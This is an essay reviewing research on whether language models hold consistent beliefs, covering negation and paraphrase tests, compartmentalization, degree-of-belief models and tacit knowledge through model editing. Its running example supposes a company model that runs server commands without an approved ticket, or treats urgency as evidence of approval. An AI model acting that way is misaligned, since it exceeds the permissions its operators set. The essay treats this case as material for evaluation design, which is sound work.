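A family score is bound to be lower than the score on one question. If every wording had been as easy for GPT-5.4-mini as the base question, and its errors had been independent, it would have got about 95% of families right. It got 60.3%. Most of the loss came from the logical rewrites, while putting a sentence in the passive voice hardly mattered. Success on paraphrases is therefore poor evidence of how this model handles contrapositives, though it is much better evidence for o4-mini, which OpenAI built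 for reasoning.

Bao and Fu (2025), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, seem to have found perfect invariance to equivalent formulations. They fine-tuned three small models, BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama, on 80 sets of rules such as "if someone is green, they are cold", linked in chains. All three scored 100% on new rule sets, and again when Bao and Fu rewrote the rules as contrapositives, double negations or up to five equivalences at once. Removing a redundant rule did not lower accuracy, but removing an essential rule cut it to 25%, and adding a contradictory fact cut it to 0%.

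Bao and Fu conclude that the models treat equivalent rules as interchangeable but fail when evidence is missing or conflicting. Their results are weak evidence that the models had learned the rules at all, because always answering "true" could explain the scores. If the correct answer to every original question is "true", a model that always says "true" will score 100% on the originals and on every equivalent rewrite. It will score 25% if removing a rule leaves one answer in four true, and 0% if the contradiction makes them all false. This shortcut would also explain why three very different models had identical scores in every condition. Calculating kappa would have exposed it, because chance agreement is 1 when every answer is the same, which leaves kappa undefined.

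*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests directly for this kind of bias. Probability operators are words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A typical prompt says that Savir must be at the party and asks, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The negated form begins "Is it false that". The 14,320 prompts cover valid and invalid inferences in both forms, with reasoning switched off wherever the model allows it. Each model's score is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the other on questions whose correct answer is "no". Always giving the same answer scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of 29 models scored above 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a score of 0.095, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question.

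The stronger models' scores are harder to interpret because some of the answer key is doubtful. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he will probably be there, so Hasan and colleagues mark "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise doesn't rule out that he will probably be there, so a careful model could reasonably answer "no". Claude Opus 4.7 got only 24.8% on negated questions about invalid inferences. On valid inferences, where the key is sound, its accuracy still fell, though by far less, from 89.2% in the affirmative form to 76.2% in the negated one.

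Ambiguity in English can also make supposedly equivalent questions differ in meaning. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on the first pair and 17.5% on the second. But people also ask "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" to invite agreement that he will. If "yes" means "yes, that is correct", the right answers all flip, and Sonnet's score on the second pair becomes 82.5%, slightly higher than on the first. Opus 4.7's score rises from 20.8% to 79.2%, against 78.1% on the first pair. Both models seem to have taken the question as an invitation to agree and then reasoned about as well as on the first pair. This explanation doesn't work for every model, since Gemma 4 31B would score only 62.8% on that reading, against 91.5%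 on the first pair.

Open questions leave less room for a "yes" bias, but negation still causes errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases where they had answered the plain version correctly, so they clearly had the fact. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Repetition was more common when a model was more confident of the original answer. In several open models, the researchers found that "not" works mainly by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favourite alternative, and that the suppression can be too weak to overcome a strong answer. People rarely ask such questions, so these rates may overstate how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

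### Compartmentalization

A model may have learned two formulations separately even if it always gives them the same answer. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) define compartmentalization as treating several presentations of the same thing as partly or wholly distinct. To study the worst case, they gave a model several copies of its vocabulary that shared no tokens. Their tokenizer has 16,384 tokens, so if token 500 means "apple" in the first copy, token 16,884 means "apple" in the second. The model is given no indication that the two are related. They divided ordinary web text evenly among the copies, so everything the model could learn from one copy, apart from the token numbers, also held for the others.

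A learner that noticed this could learn English once and use it with every vocabulary, but the models mostly didn't. With eight vocabularies, a model with 41.9 million parameters (weights) needed five times as many training steps to reach a given prediction error as it did with one. Final error also rose with the number of vocabularies, in models from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters, which suggests that duplicates were using up limited capacity. Sharing was possible, because a model that began training with matching numbers for matching tokens did as well as one with a single vocabulary, but ordinary training from a random start didn't produce that result.

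Howe and Wingate then added passages that appeared twice, in two different vocabularies. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few vocabularies they still had to learn the same content separately in each. The translations started to help only with eight vocabularies, and at a billion parameters they had to make up half the training data to do so. So a model can translate between two presentations while still storing their shared content separately. The company therefore can't conclude that one rule governs its model's behaviour under both ticket wordings just because the model, when asked, classifies them as equivalent.

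In a more realistic experiment, Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them as short biographies and as question-answer pairs. A 35-million-parameter model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. When the model was trained on both formats, its accuracy on biographies fell to 51.5% if each format had its own vocabulary and to 18.8% if they shared one, while accuracy on the question-answer pairs stayed near 100%. Learning one format used capacity needed for the other instead of helping the model learn it. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people to strain this small model's capacity, and most of their other results come from single training runs. Larger models have more capacity and may share more between formats.

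*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from larger models too. It uses 384 questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, written from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages and translated into the other eleven. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the late-2024 and early-2025 models tested, gave the right answer in another language for 65% of the facts it knew in the original one. Sharing a script helped a lot, with transfer at 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. The missing Wikipedia articles are only a rough guide to what the training data lacked, so some apparent transfers may be facts that the model saw in both languages.

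### Three causes of disagreement

A model may answer one formulation correctly and another incorrectly for at least three reasons. It may not have stored the fact, and may have got the right answer by luck or from a cue in the wording. It may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Or it may have misread the question it got wrong. An evaluator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and asking the failed question again.

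| Change to the prompt | Fact not stored | Fact stored but not retrieved | Question misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the fact | Answer becomes correct | Answer becomes correct | Answer stays wrong |
| Add a reminder that doesn't contain the answer | Answer stays wrong | Answer often becomes correct | Answer usually stays wrong |
| Explain what the question is asking | Answer stays wrong | Answer usually stays wrong | Answer becomes correct |

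To test storage, Calderon and colleagues gave each model the Wikipedia text that comes just before a fact, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They sampled eight responses without reasoning and counted the fact as stored if most of the gradable responses were right on either task. They counted a fact as known only if the model met the same standard on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction. By the storage test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. These results are good evidence of a retrieval problem, although the preceding text in the storage test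 can also help a model guess.

Goldman and colleagues' results with reminders suggest the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash transferred 62.3% of the facts it knew in their original language. Telling it that the knowledge might be in another language raised this only to 64.4%, but naming the language raised it to 70.0%, and giving the original article's title raised it to 75.8%. With the article's text in the prompt, still in the original language, the model reached 96.0%, so misreading can explain at most a few of the failures.

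Misreading the question explains many of the model errors reported in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026). The prompts say "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but ten open models often answered otherwise when X was false. In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked whether X was true, which nobody had asked. An instruction not to fact-check raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% across four ways of stating a belief, while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. Neither instruction added information about what the user believed, so much of the original failure can't have come from missing information.

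The ticket rule is already in the company's prompt, so storage isn't the issue. If the model runs a command without a ticket under the second wording, the company can ask it in a fresh conversation what that wording requires for the same request. A wrong answer suggests that the model has misread the two negatives. If it correctly says that the command must not run, but still runs it when acting, none of the three causes fits. The model may have understood the rule and prioritized something else, which would worry a safety evaluator more.

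### With and without step-by-step reasoning

All these results can change when a model writes out reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it hadn't stored. Because these facts don't require a chain of deductions, the difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps models recall what they have stored. Some of the recovered answers could still be inferences or educated guesses, so Calderon and colleagues left reasoning out of their test for storage.

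Reasoning can also introduce new errors. In Gu and Chen's results, it raised GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, so overall consistency didn't change. With reasoning, the model began answering "Cannot be determined" to the "all" and "some" questions, 119 times out of 250, and Gu and Chen count all of those answers as wrong. Some may be defensible if the question moves from "all" to "some". In modern logic, "all the requests have tickets" is true even when there are no requests, so it doesn't imply that some request has a ticket. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step with its built-in reasoning off raised its family consistency by only 1.4 points, while built-in reasoning raised it by 25 points.

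An evaluator should therefore run the family both with and without reasoning and report the results separately. If the company's model will skip reasoning to save time when it runs commands, the evaluator should rely on its consistency without reasoning. Hasan and colleagues mostly tested models that had no chance to reason, so their results may not apply to a model that reasons first.

### Limits of performance or absence of belief

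A defender of coarse attribution can reply that these failures show limits of performance, not an absence of belief. People also fail to recall things they know, and Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failure to recall stored facts to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. On this view, a model that gets the contrapositive wrong may still believe the rule, just as someone who miscounts her change still knows how to add.

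The reply is convincing when a small aid that doesn't contain the answer enables the model to give it. This covers many of the reverse questions to GPT-5, a fair share of the failures across languages, and the user beliefs that models overlooked while fact-checking. The reply is much less convincing for Berglund and colleagues' invented facts. If the model gives the correct name no more probability than a random one, there is no sign that it holds a belief in that direction but fails to express it.

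A model that performs well in both directions may still store the fact separately for each. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined training methods that overcome the reversal curse. These methods worked only when training made the model predict each name from the other, and the model's internal representations looked like two separate entries, one for each direction. Someone who attributes beliefs by behaviour alone could still credit such a model with one belief, but a correction in one direction might not reach the other.

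The company needs to name the performance limit it blames in advance, just as it would if it appealed to fragmentation. If the model believes the rule but has trouble with double negatives, then removing the negatives should restore good behaviour, and other rules with two negatives should cause similar trouble. If neither happens, the company has no evidence for the performance limit.

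## Inferring one degree of belief from many different answers

An evaluator can consider many answers together instead of comparing them in pairs. A probability estimate, a yes-or-no decision and a bet take different forms, but they may all depend on how likely the model thinks something is. If the evaluator can infer that degree of belief from some of the answers and use it to predict the others, that is a good reason to attribute one belief instead of several.

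### What interpretationism requires of the evidence

Interpretationists look for this kind of success. In the version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, an attribution must predict a system's actions well enough, but not perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or intelligence for belief, so even very simple creatures could have beliefs.

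"Well enough" covers accuracy, power and tractability, the criteria Beckmann and Butlin list. "The model believes that its users read English" may be accurate, but it predicts very little. A list with a separate belief for every prompt might predict a great deal, but nobody could use it. The predictions also have to cover situations that haven't come up. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares interpretationism with dispositionalism, the view that believing something is being disposed to act as if it were true. It finds that both views rest on how an agent is disposed to act.

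Beliefs predict actions only in combination with desires. A model that advises against a kidney test may think disease is unlikely, or it may put little weight on missing a case. An evaluator who can assume any desire can therefore defend almost any belief attribution. Goldstein and Levinstein see another threat to belief attribution in the fact that a small change of prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest in reply that each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. An evaluator could use either reply to excuse many failed predictions, so it matters how stable the answers are.

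### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder measure this stability for yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. They let a hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, stand for the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. They then assume that each of the model's answers about that patient depends on $z$ and otherwise only on chance. For a decision with two options, the formula is

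$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Here $a = 1$ means the model acts, for example by recommending a test, and $\Pr(a = 1 \mid z)$ is the probability that it does so at a given $z$. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. $\alpha$ reflects how readily the model acts under a particular prompt, and $\beta$ reflects how sharply its behaviour changes as $z$ rises. Each prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are the same for all patients, while $z$ varies from patient to patient.

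Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = \ln 4$, so the odds of acting are four times the square of the odds $z/(1-z)$. At $z = \frac{1}{3}$ the odds $z/(1-z)$ are one to two, and the model is equally likely to act or not act. At $z = 0.5$ it acts 80% of the time, and at $z = 0.2$ it acts 20% of the time. The model's fitted threshold for that prompt is the value of $z$ at which it is equally likely to act or not act. The threshold is one third here, and in general it lies where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$. When the prompt asks for a numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's reports scatter randomly around $z$, which ties $z$ to the ordinary probability scale.

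Because $\beta$ is positive, the link between belief and action is monotone, meaning that a higher $z$ never makes action less likely. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour. If a model answered sixteen yes-or-no prompts at random, a theorist could write the answers as the digits of a number, such as 0.1011…, and define the link so that the third digit gives the answer to the third prompt. The number would reproduce every answer without being a degree of belief in anything. Trying to predict unseen answers would reveal this problem, since fifteen random digits don't help predict the sixteenth. But it wouldn't detect a problem with a model that reliably tests patients at 10% and 30% and never at 20%. A monotone link rules out that pattern too, and rightly, because nobody who wants to catch kidney disease has a reason to behave that way.

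The experiment covers three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- In kidney-disease screening, the model reads a real patient's profile from a US health survey.
- In Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team, the model reads a transcript as one player saw it and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
- In scientific forecasting, the model reads about two conditions of a social science experiment and judges whether the first produced the higher average response.

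Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen outputs for each case. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five numerical ranges and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were decisions. Smolin and Wilder fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the rest of the formula on one set of cases and made their predictions on another. For a new patient, they inferred $z$ from the three probability judgements and predicted the thirteen decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the judgements.

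They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, scores ran from about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of $z$. Scores were much lower for less capable models, which still tended to act more often as $z$ rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The weaker models' scores may also be too high, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all sixteen outputs followed the required format. Llama 3.1 70B met that condition in only 63% of the Werewolf cases.

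One number also seems to be enough. Adding a second hidden number, or making the monotone link more flexible, barely changed the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also looked for information about the truth that $z$ did not capture. If, among patients with the same $z$, those the model chose to test had kidney disease more often, the model would be using information about them that its inferred belief left out. For highly capable models, this leftover association was small, averaging under 5% relative to how common the outcome was.

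### Predicting unseen framings and domains

So far, the observer has seen how the model responds to each prompt in other cases. A coarse attribution should also work for a kind of prompt that nobody has tried on the model. Twelve of the thirteen decisions allow us to test this, because they come from Smolin and Wilder's matched sets of threshold, cost and bet prompts.

In the set with a threshold of 33.3%, a missed case counts twice as much as a false alarm, and the bet offers 2:1 odds. The table shows a risk-neutral agent's choices for two invented patients.

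| Framing | Patient with a 40% chance of disease | Patient with a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 40% is above 33.3%, so test | 25% is below 33.3%, so don't test |
| Costs | Not testing costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and testing costs 0.6, so test | Not testing costs 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and testing costs 0.75, so don't test |
| Bet | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = +0.2, so accept | 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 = −0.25, so decline |

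The other sets imply thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. To predict an unseen framing, Smolin and Wilder could no longer fit a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to each prompt, so they used

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold that the prompt implies and every framing shares one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$. They fitted this formula on two framings and predicted the third. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and finally combined the two tests, so that both the framing and the domain were new.

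For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs of cases in the right order and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, even in the combined test. For less capable models, the predictions were much less accurate than in the original test. These results support coarse attribution better than the first set do, because the observer could not learn the habits attached to a particular framing. They also meet the requirement for power, since a belief inferred from one group of decisions predicts others that look quite different.

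For the best models, an evaluator may not need sixteen prompts. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all the other outputs with predictions based only on the model's numerical probability. In the best models, the probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance above chance, but in weak models it was a much poorer substitute. An evaluator who relies on one stated probability should therefore first check, on a sample of cases, that it predicts what the model does.

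### Coherent beliefs behind incompatible answers

A model can have a coherent degree of belief and still give answers that seem to contradict each other. Suppose that under the threshold prompt a model tests patients whenever $z$ is above one third, as instructed, but takes the matching bet only when $z$ is above one half. For the patient at 40%, it recommends the test and declines the bet. An evaluator who sees only these two answers will conclude that the model has no settled view about this patient. If the evaluator knew both thresholds, they could predict both answers, and also that the model accepts the bet for a patient at 60%.

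Smolin and Wilder found patterns like this in weaker models. They compared the fitted thresholds of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, with those the prompts implied. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to following the instructions. The weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing. Models also often required a higher probability to bet than to take the equivalent action, as a risk-averse agent would. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weak model's answers may all reflect one underlying degree of belief, even though the model doesn't convert it consistently into numbers or choices.

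This is a reasonable defence of coarse attribution, but it makes the attributed belief less informative. An observer can tell which patients the model thinks are more likely to be ill, but not whether it will act on that belief for a given patient. An evaluator could also use the defence to explain away failures, just as fragmentation does if the evaluator adds a belief state for every failure. The safeguard is that the thresholds come from other cases and have to work on new ones. In the tests with unseen framings, a separate threshold for each framing was not available, and the weaker models lost accuracy.

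A shifted threshold and a changed belief call for different remedies. Suppose the company's model sometimes receives requests whose approval is unclear, perhaps because the approver's name is missing from the staff list. The company could ask the model in separate conversations how likely the approval is to be valid, marking the request routine in one and urgent in the other. If the model answers 60% both times but runs the command only when the request is urgent, urgency has probably lowered its threshold for acting, and the company should state how certain the model has to be. If the estimate rises to 90% for the urgent request, the model is treating urgency as evidence of approval. A stricter threshold would then help little, because the model would believe it had met the threshold.

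### Whether the belief belongs to the weights or to one conversation

This leaves open whose degree of belief $z$ is. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the weights as a candidate partly because their behaviour varies so much between contexts, and Goldstein and Lederman agree that no attribution of beliefs and desires adequately predicts the weights' behaviour. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a provider may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in different states, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

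Smolin and Wilder tested part of this dispute experimentally. They gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the unknown was, without asking it to settle on a number. They then had the model continue from each passage five times, asking for a numerical probability each time, which produced 750 answers per model and domain.

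The passage that came before an answer typically accounted for about half of the variation in answers about the same case. This is evidence that beliefs don't belong entirely to the weights. Smolin and Wilder then wrote 20 passages per case and put all 16 prompts after each one. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when $z$ was inferred from answers that followed the same passage rather than a different one. But answers that followed a different passage still had real predictive value.

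So for these questions an observer can attribute a rough degree of belief to the weights and a more exact one to the conversation. The result doesn't refute Goldstein and Lederman, because they are also concerned with desires, and most of these decision prompts told the model what to aim for. It also doesn't show how large the conversation's share is in the strongest models, since neither of the two models tested was among them. An evaluator who wants to predict what a model will do late in a long task should still measure its belief at that point, with the preceding text in place.

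The experiment doesn't settle what carries a belief through a conversation. Jonathan Birch argues that successive steps share only the transcript and similar weights, which he considers too little for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores vectors (lists of numbers) computed from each earlier token, which later steps use directly. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the first hundred involves 64,000 such connections. Smolin and Wilder restarted their branches by replaying the text, and the same weights compute essentially the same vectors from the same text, so their results fit either view.

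### From one unknown to a whole worldview

An evaluator could make a much coarser attribution, that a model has a general outlook that affects its answers on many subjects. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two psychological questionnaires about what the world is like. One has 42 questions on topics such as human nature and the source of morality, with 119 possible positions in total. The models agreed on about half of these positions, and each model's answers were fairly stable over ten repetitions.

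Lopez-Sola and colleagues, much like interpretationists, define belief by whether attributing it helps to explain and predict behaviour. Stable questionnaire answers alone don't meet that standard, because a score only summarises the answers used to calculate it. Evidence comparable to Smolin and Wilder's would require inferring a worldview from some answers and using it to correctly predict different ones.

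The answers also depended on the prompt. Telling a model it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed more positions than telling it only that it was a tax accountant. A 171-word contemplative prompt changed more than half of the positions, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues report that it also made responses to harmful requests safer. They suggest that worldviews shape behaviour, but the prompt included "boundless care" among its principles, so it could have affected the questionnaire and the safety test separately. It is safer to attribute these outlooks to a model under a particular prompt than to its weights.

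### What good prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder's evidence covers single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they leave plans with many steps to future work. Their prompts also don't test negations or contrapositives, so a model could do very well here and still fail the agreement tests for rewordings. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate and compare it with the stated threshold. This explicit arithmetic would make its decisions coherent, but the same model might be less coherent when it has to decide without writing out its reasoning first.

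Accurate predictions also don't establish that a single internal state produces the answers. A model could have a separate habit for each of the sixteen prompts, all of which make "yes" more likely for older patients and those with diabetes. The probability of "yes" would then rise and fall together across the prompts from patient to patient, and one $z$ would predict the answers well, even though nothing inside the model represented the risk of kidney disease. The branching experiment reduces this worry by holding the patient fixed, but the answers in each branch still shared a visible cause, the reasoning that preceded them.

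An interpretationist can accept all this and still attribute the belief, since the habits and the single state predict the same answers. The difference may appear only after retraining, as with two separately stored wordings of the ticket rule. New training on the betting prompts should change the other decisions too if one internal estimate of risk causes all of these decisions, but it need not if the model has sixteen separate habits.

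## Finding out which of several fitting rules the model learned

A model's answers usually fit more than one rule. Some of these rules predict different answers to untested requests, so evaluators can tell them apart with new test cases. Others predict the same answer to every possible request, as sixteen separate habits and a single estimate of risk might. In that case, evaluators can find out which one the model learned only by examining the process inside it.

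### Rules that differ on untested cases

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers may fit two rules equally well. One is that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the other is that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. A picture of an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish between the two rules. She also describes a real image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every horse picture in its training data had one. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier did well on them and nobody noticed that it was relying on the watermark.

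The company faces the same problem with the word "approved", which appeared in every trial request with a ticket and in no other. Suppose that those requests also all came from managers, and the rest didn't. The trial then covers only two of the eight combinations of ticket, word and manager, and a rule about any one of the three features fits all the results. Two kinds of request without a ticket would separate these rules:

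| Request without an approved ticket | Ticket rule | Word rule | Manager rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "approved", from a junior employee | Don't run | May run | Don't run |
| Doesn't contain "approved", from a manager | Don't run | Don't run | May run |

"May run" is only a permission, so the company should use commands that the model readily runs when there is a ticket. Otherwise, the model may be refusing because of the command itself. If the model refuses both kinds of request, the result fits the ticket rule, but it also fits a stricter rule that requires both a ticket and the word "approved". To rule out the stricter rule, the company would need to test a request with a ticket but without the word.

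No finite set of tests can rule out every rival rule, because someone can always invent one with an exception for an untested case. The company can still look for the likely rivals, which are rules about whatever accompanied tickets in the training data or the trial.

Tests like these show that the model conforms to a rule, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule, whatever process produces that behaviour. They can't show whether the model stores one rule for both ticket wordings or a separate rule for each.

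### Quine's challenge and Evans's answer

Philosophers met this problem in the 1960s, when the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, following its rules without being able to state them. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that different sets of rules can allow the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour fits all of them equally well. If she can't state any of the rules, what makes it true that one set guides her speech and another merely fits it?

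Gareth Evans answered in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) with a tiny language. It has ten names, $a$ to $j$, and ten predicates, $F$ to $O$. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. Here are two theories of what they mean:

- The first has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One of them might be "'$Fa$' is true if and only if Anna is bald".
- The second has 21 axioms. Ten say what each name refers to (for example, "'$a$' refers to Anna"), and ten say what each predicate applies to ("'$F$' applies to bald things"). The last says that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to.

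The 21 axioms imply that "$Fa$" is true if and only if Anna is bald, and they imply the meanings of the other 99 sentences in the same way. A speaker's use of the 100 sentences can't reveal which theory is true of her.

Evans proposed reading each axiom as a claim about a separate state of the speaker that helps to explain what she understands. On the 21-axiom theory, a single state helps to explain her grasp of all ten sentences that contain $a$. On the 100-axiom theory, ten unrelated states do so. The theories now predict different patterns when she learns or loses part of the language:

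| Event | 100 separate states | 21 states |
|---|---|---|
| She learns a new name from two sentences | She understands those two sentences | She understands the name with all ten predicates |
| An injury destroys one state | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences that share a name or predicate |

A speaker with 100 separate states could lose all ten sentences containing $a$ at once only by coincidence, but we would expect a speaker with 21 states to lose them together.

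The company can run a version of this experiment. It writes the ticket rule in ten wordings and tests each with ten kinds of command, for 100 combinations. It then trains the model, under one wording only, to require two approvals before restarting the mail server. If the model uses a single stored rule for all ten wordings, the new requirement should also appear under the other nine. If it has stored each wording separately, the requirement should mostly be limited to the trained wording. Either way, the model should still require only one approval for the other nine kinds of command. If it requires two for those, the training has probably just made it more cautious, and the spread across wordings is little evidence of how it stores the rule.

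### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Martin Davies set out conditions for a neural network to have tacit knowledge of a rule rather than merely conform to it. Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. **Semantic description.** The network's inputs and outputs must represent something. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" both concern the location of the same tower.
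2. **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls this a causal common factor. The imaginary network needs one such factor for all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for the Brandenburg Gate.
3. **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with related meanings must share some physical property that brings the common factor into play. ("Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

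A network that had memorised every prompt separately would give the same answers but fail the condition of causal systematicity.

Davies argued that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Without a property common to both patterns, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both, so the network lacks causal systematicity and therefore tacit knowledge.

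Budding replies that the shared property needn't be identical in each case. Language models turn words into vectors, and words with similar meanings get nearby vectors. She argues that this closeness is enough for a model to recognise related inputs and process them alike.

She may concede more than she has to in her reply. In most current language models, the token "coffee" starts with the same vector wherever it appears, and later layers add the influence of the context, so two prompts that contain the word share a property at the input. The weaker condition matters more when prompts don't share words, as with "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that opened for the 1889 World's Fair". Similar vectors make it possible for one mechanism to handle both phrases but don't guarantee it, so researchers still have to test for causal systematicity.

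### Testing for a common factor by intervention

Budding's test is to change the suspected common factor and see which answers change. If one mechanism handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, altering it should change all of those answers but none of the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. In the network that memorised each prompt, altering one route should change only one answer.

Budding's evidence that real models pass is a 2022 study by Meng, Bau and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They disrupted a language model's activity until it no longer gave the right completion, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Certain modules in the middle layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues treated these modules as stores in which a pattern for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves information about the tower. They edited the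 weights of one module so that the same pattern retrieved information associated with Rome. The model then placed the tower in Rome when given paraphrases as well as the original prompt, and most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding regards this as preliminary evidence that some language models have causal common factors and therefore tacit knowledge, and she still calls it preliminary in her doctoral thesis of November 2025, *What do language models know when they know language?*

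Later work on editing makes it look weaker. As Budding acknowledges, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was in the edited module, because the edit may have introduced a new association strong enough to override the old one, wherever the old one was. Cohen and colleagues also reported in 2023 that edited models often failed to update other facts that follow from the edit. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues tested implanted beliefs and found that such edits don't implant beliefs deeply.

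Another problem with the paraphrases is that prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" both contain the tower's name, and the edit takes effect at the last token of that name. The common factor may therefore belong to the name and not to the fact. Asking where the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair stands, or which famous tower stands in Rome, would help to tell these possibilities apart.

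Meng and colleagues show that a single place in a network can control many answers about the Eiffel Tower. Budding's argument requires more, because a causal common factor must be what normally produces those answers.

### Different processes behind correct sums

Rival processes are easier to see in arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the right answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The networks use at least two methods to do this.

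In the Clock method, a network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. At 30 degrees per hour, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees.

In the Pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, which is also 2, the midpoint is at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10, for example, is the centre of the circle, which lies on every such line. A network can solve this problem by using further circles that arrange the numbers differently.

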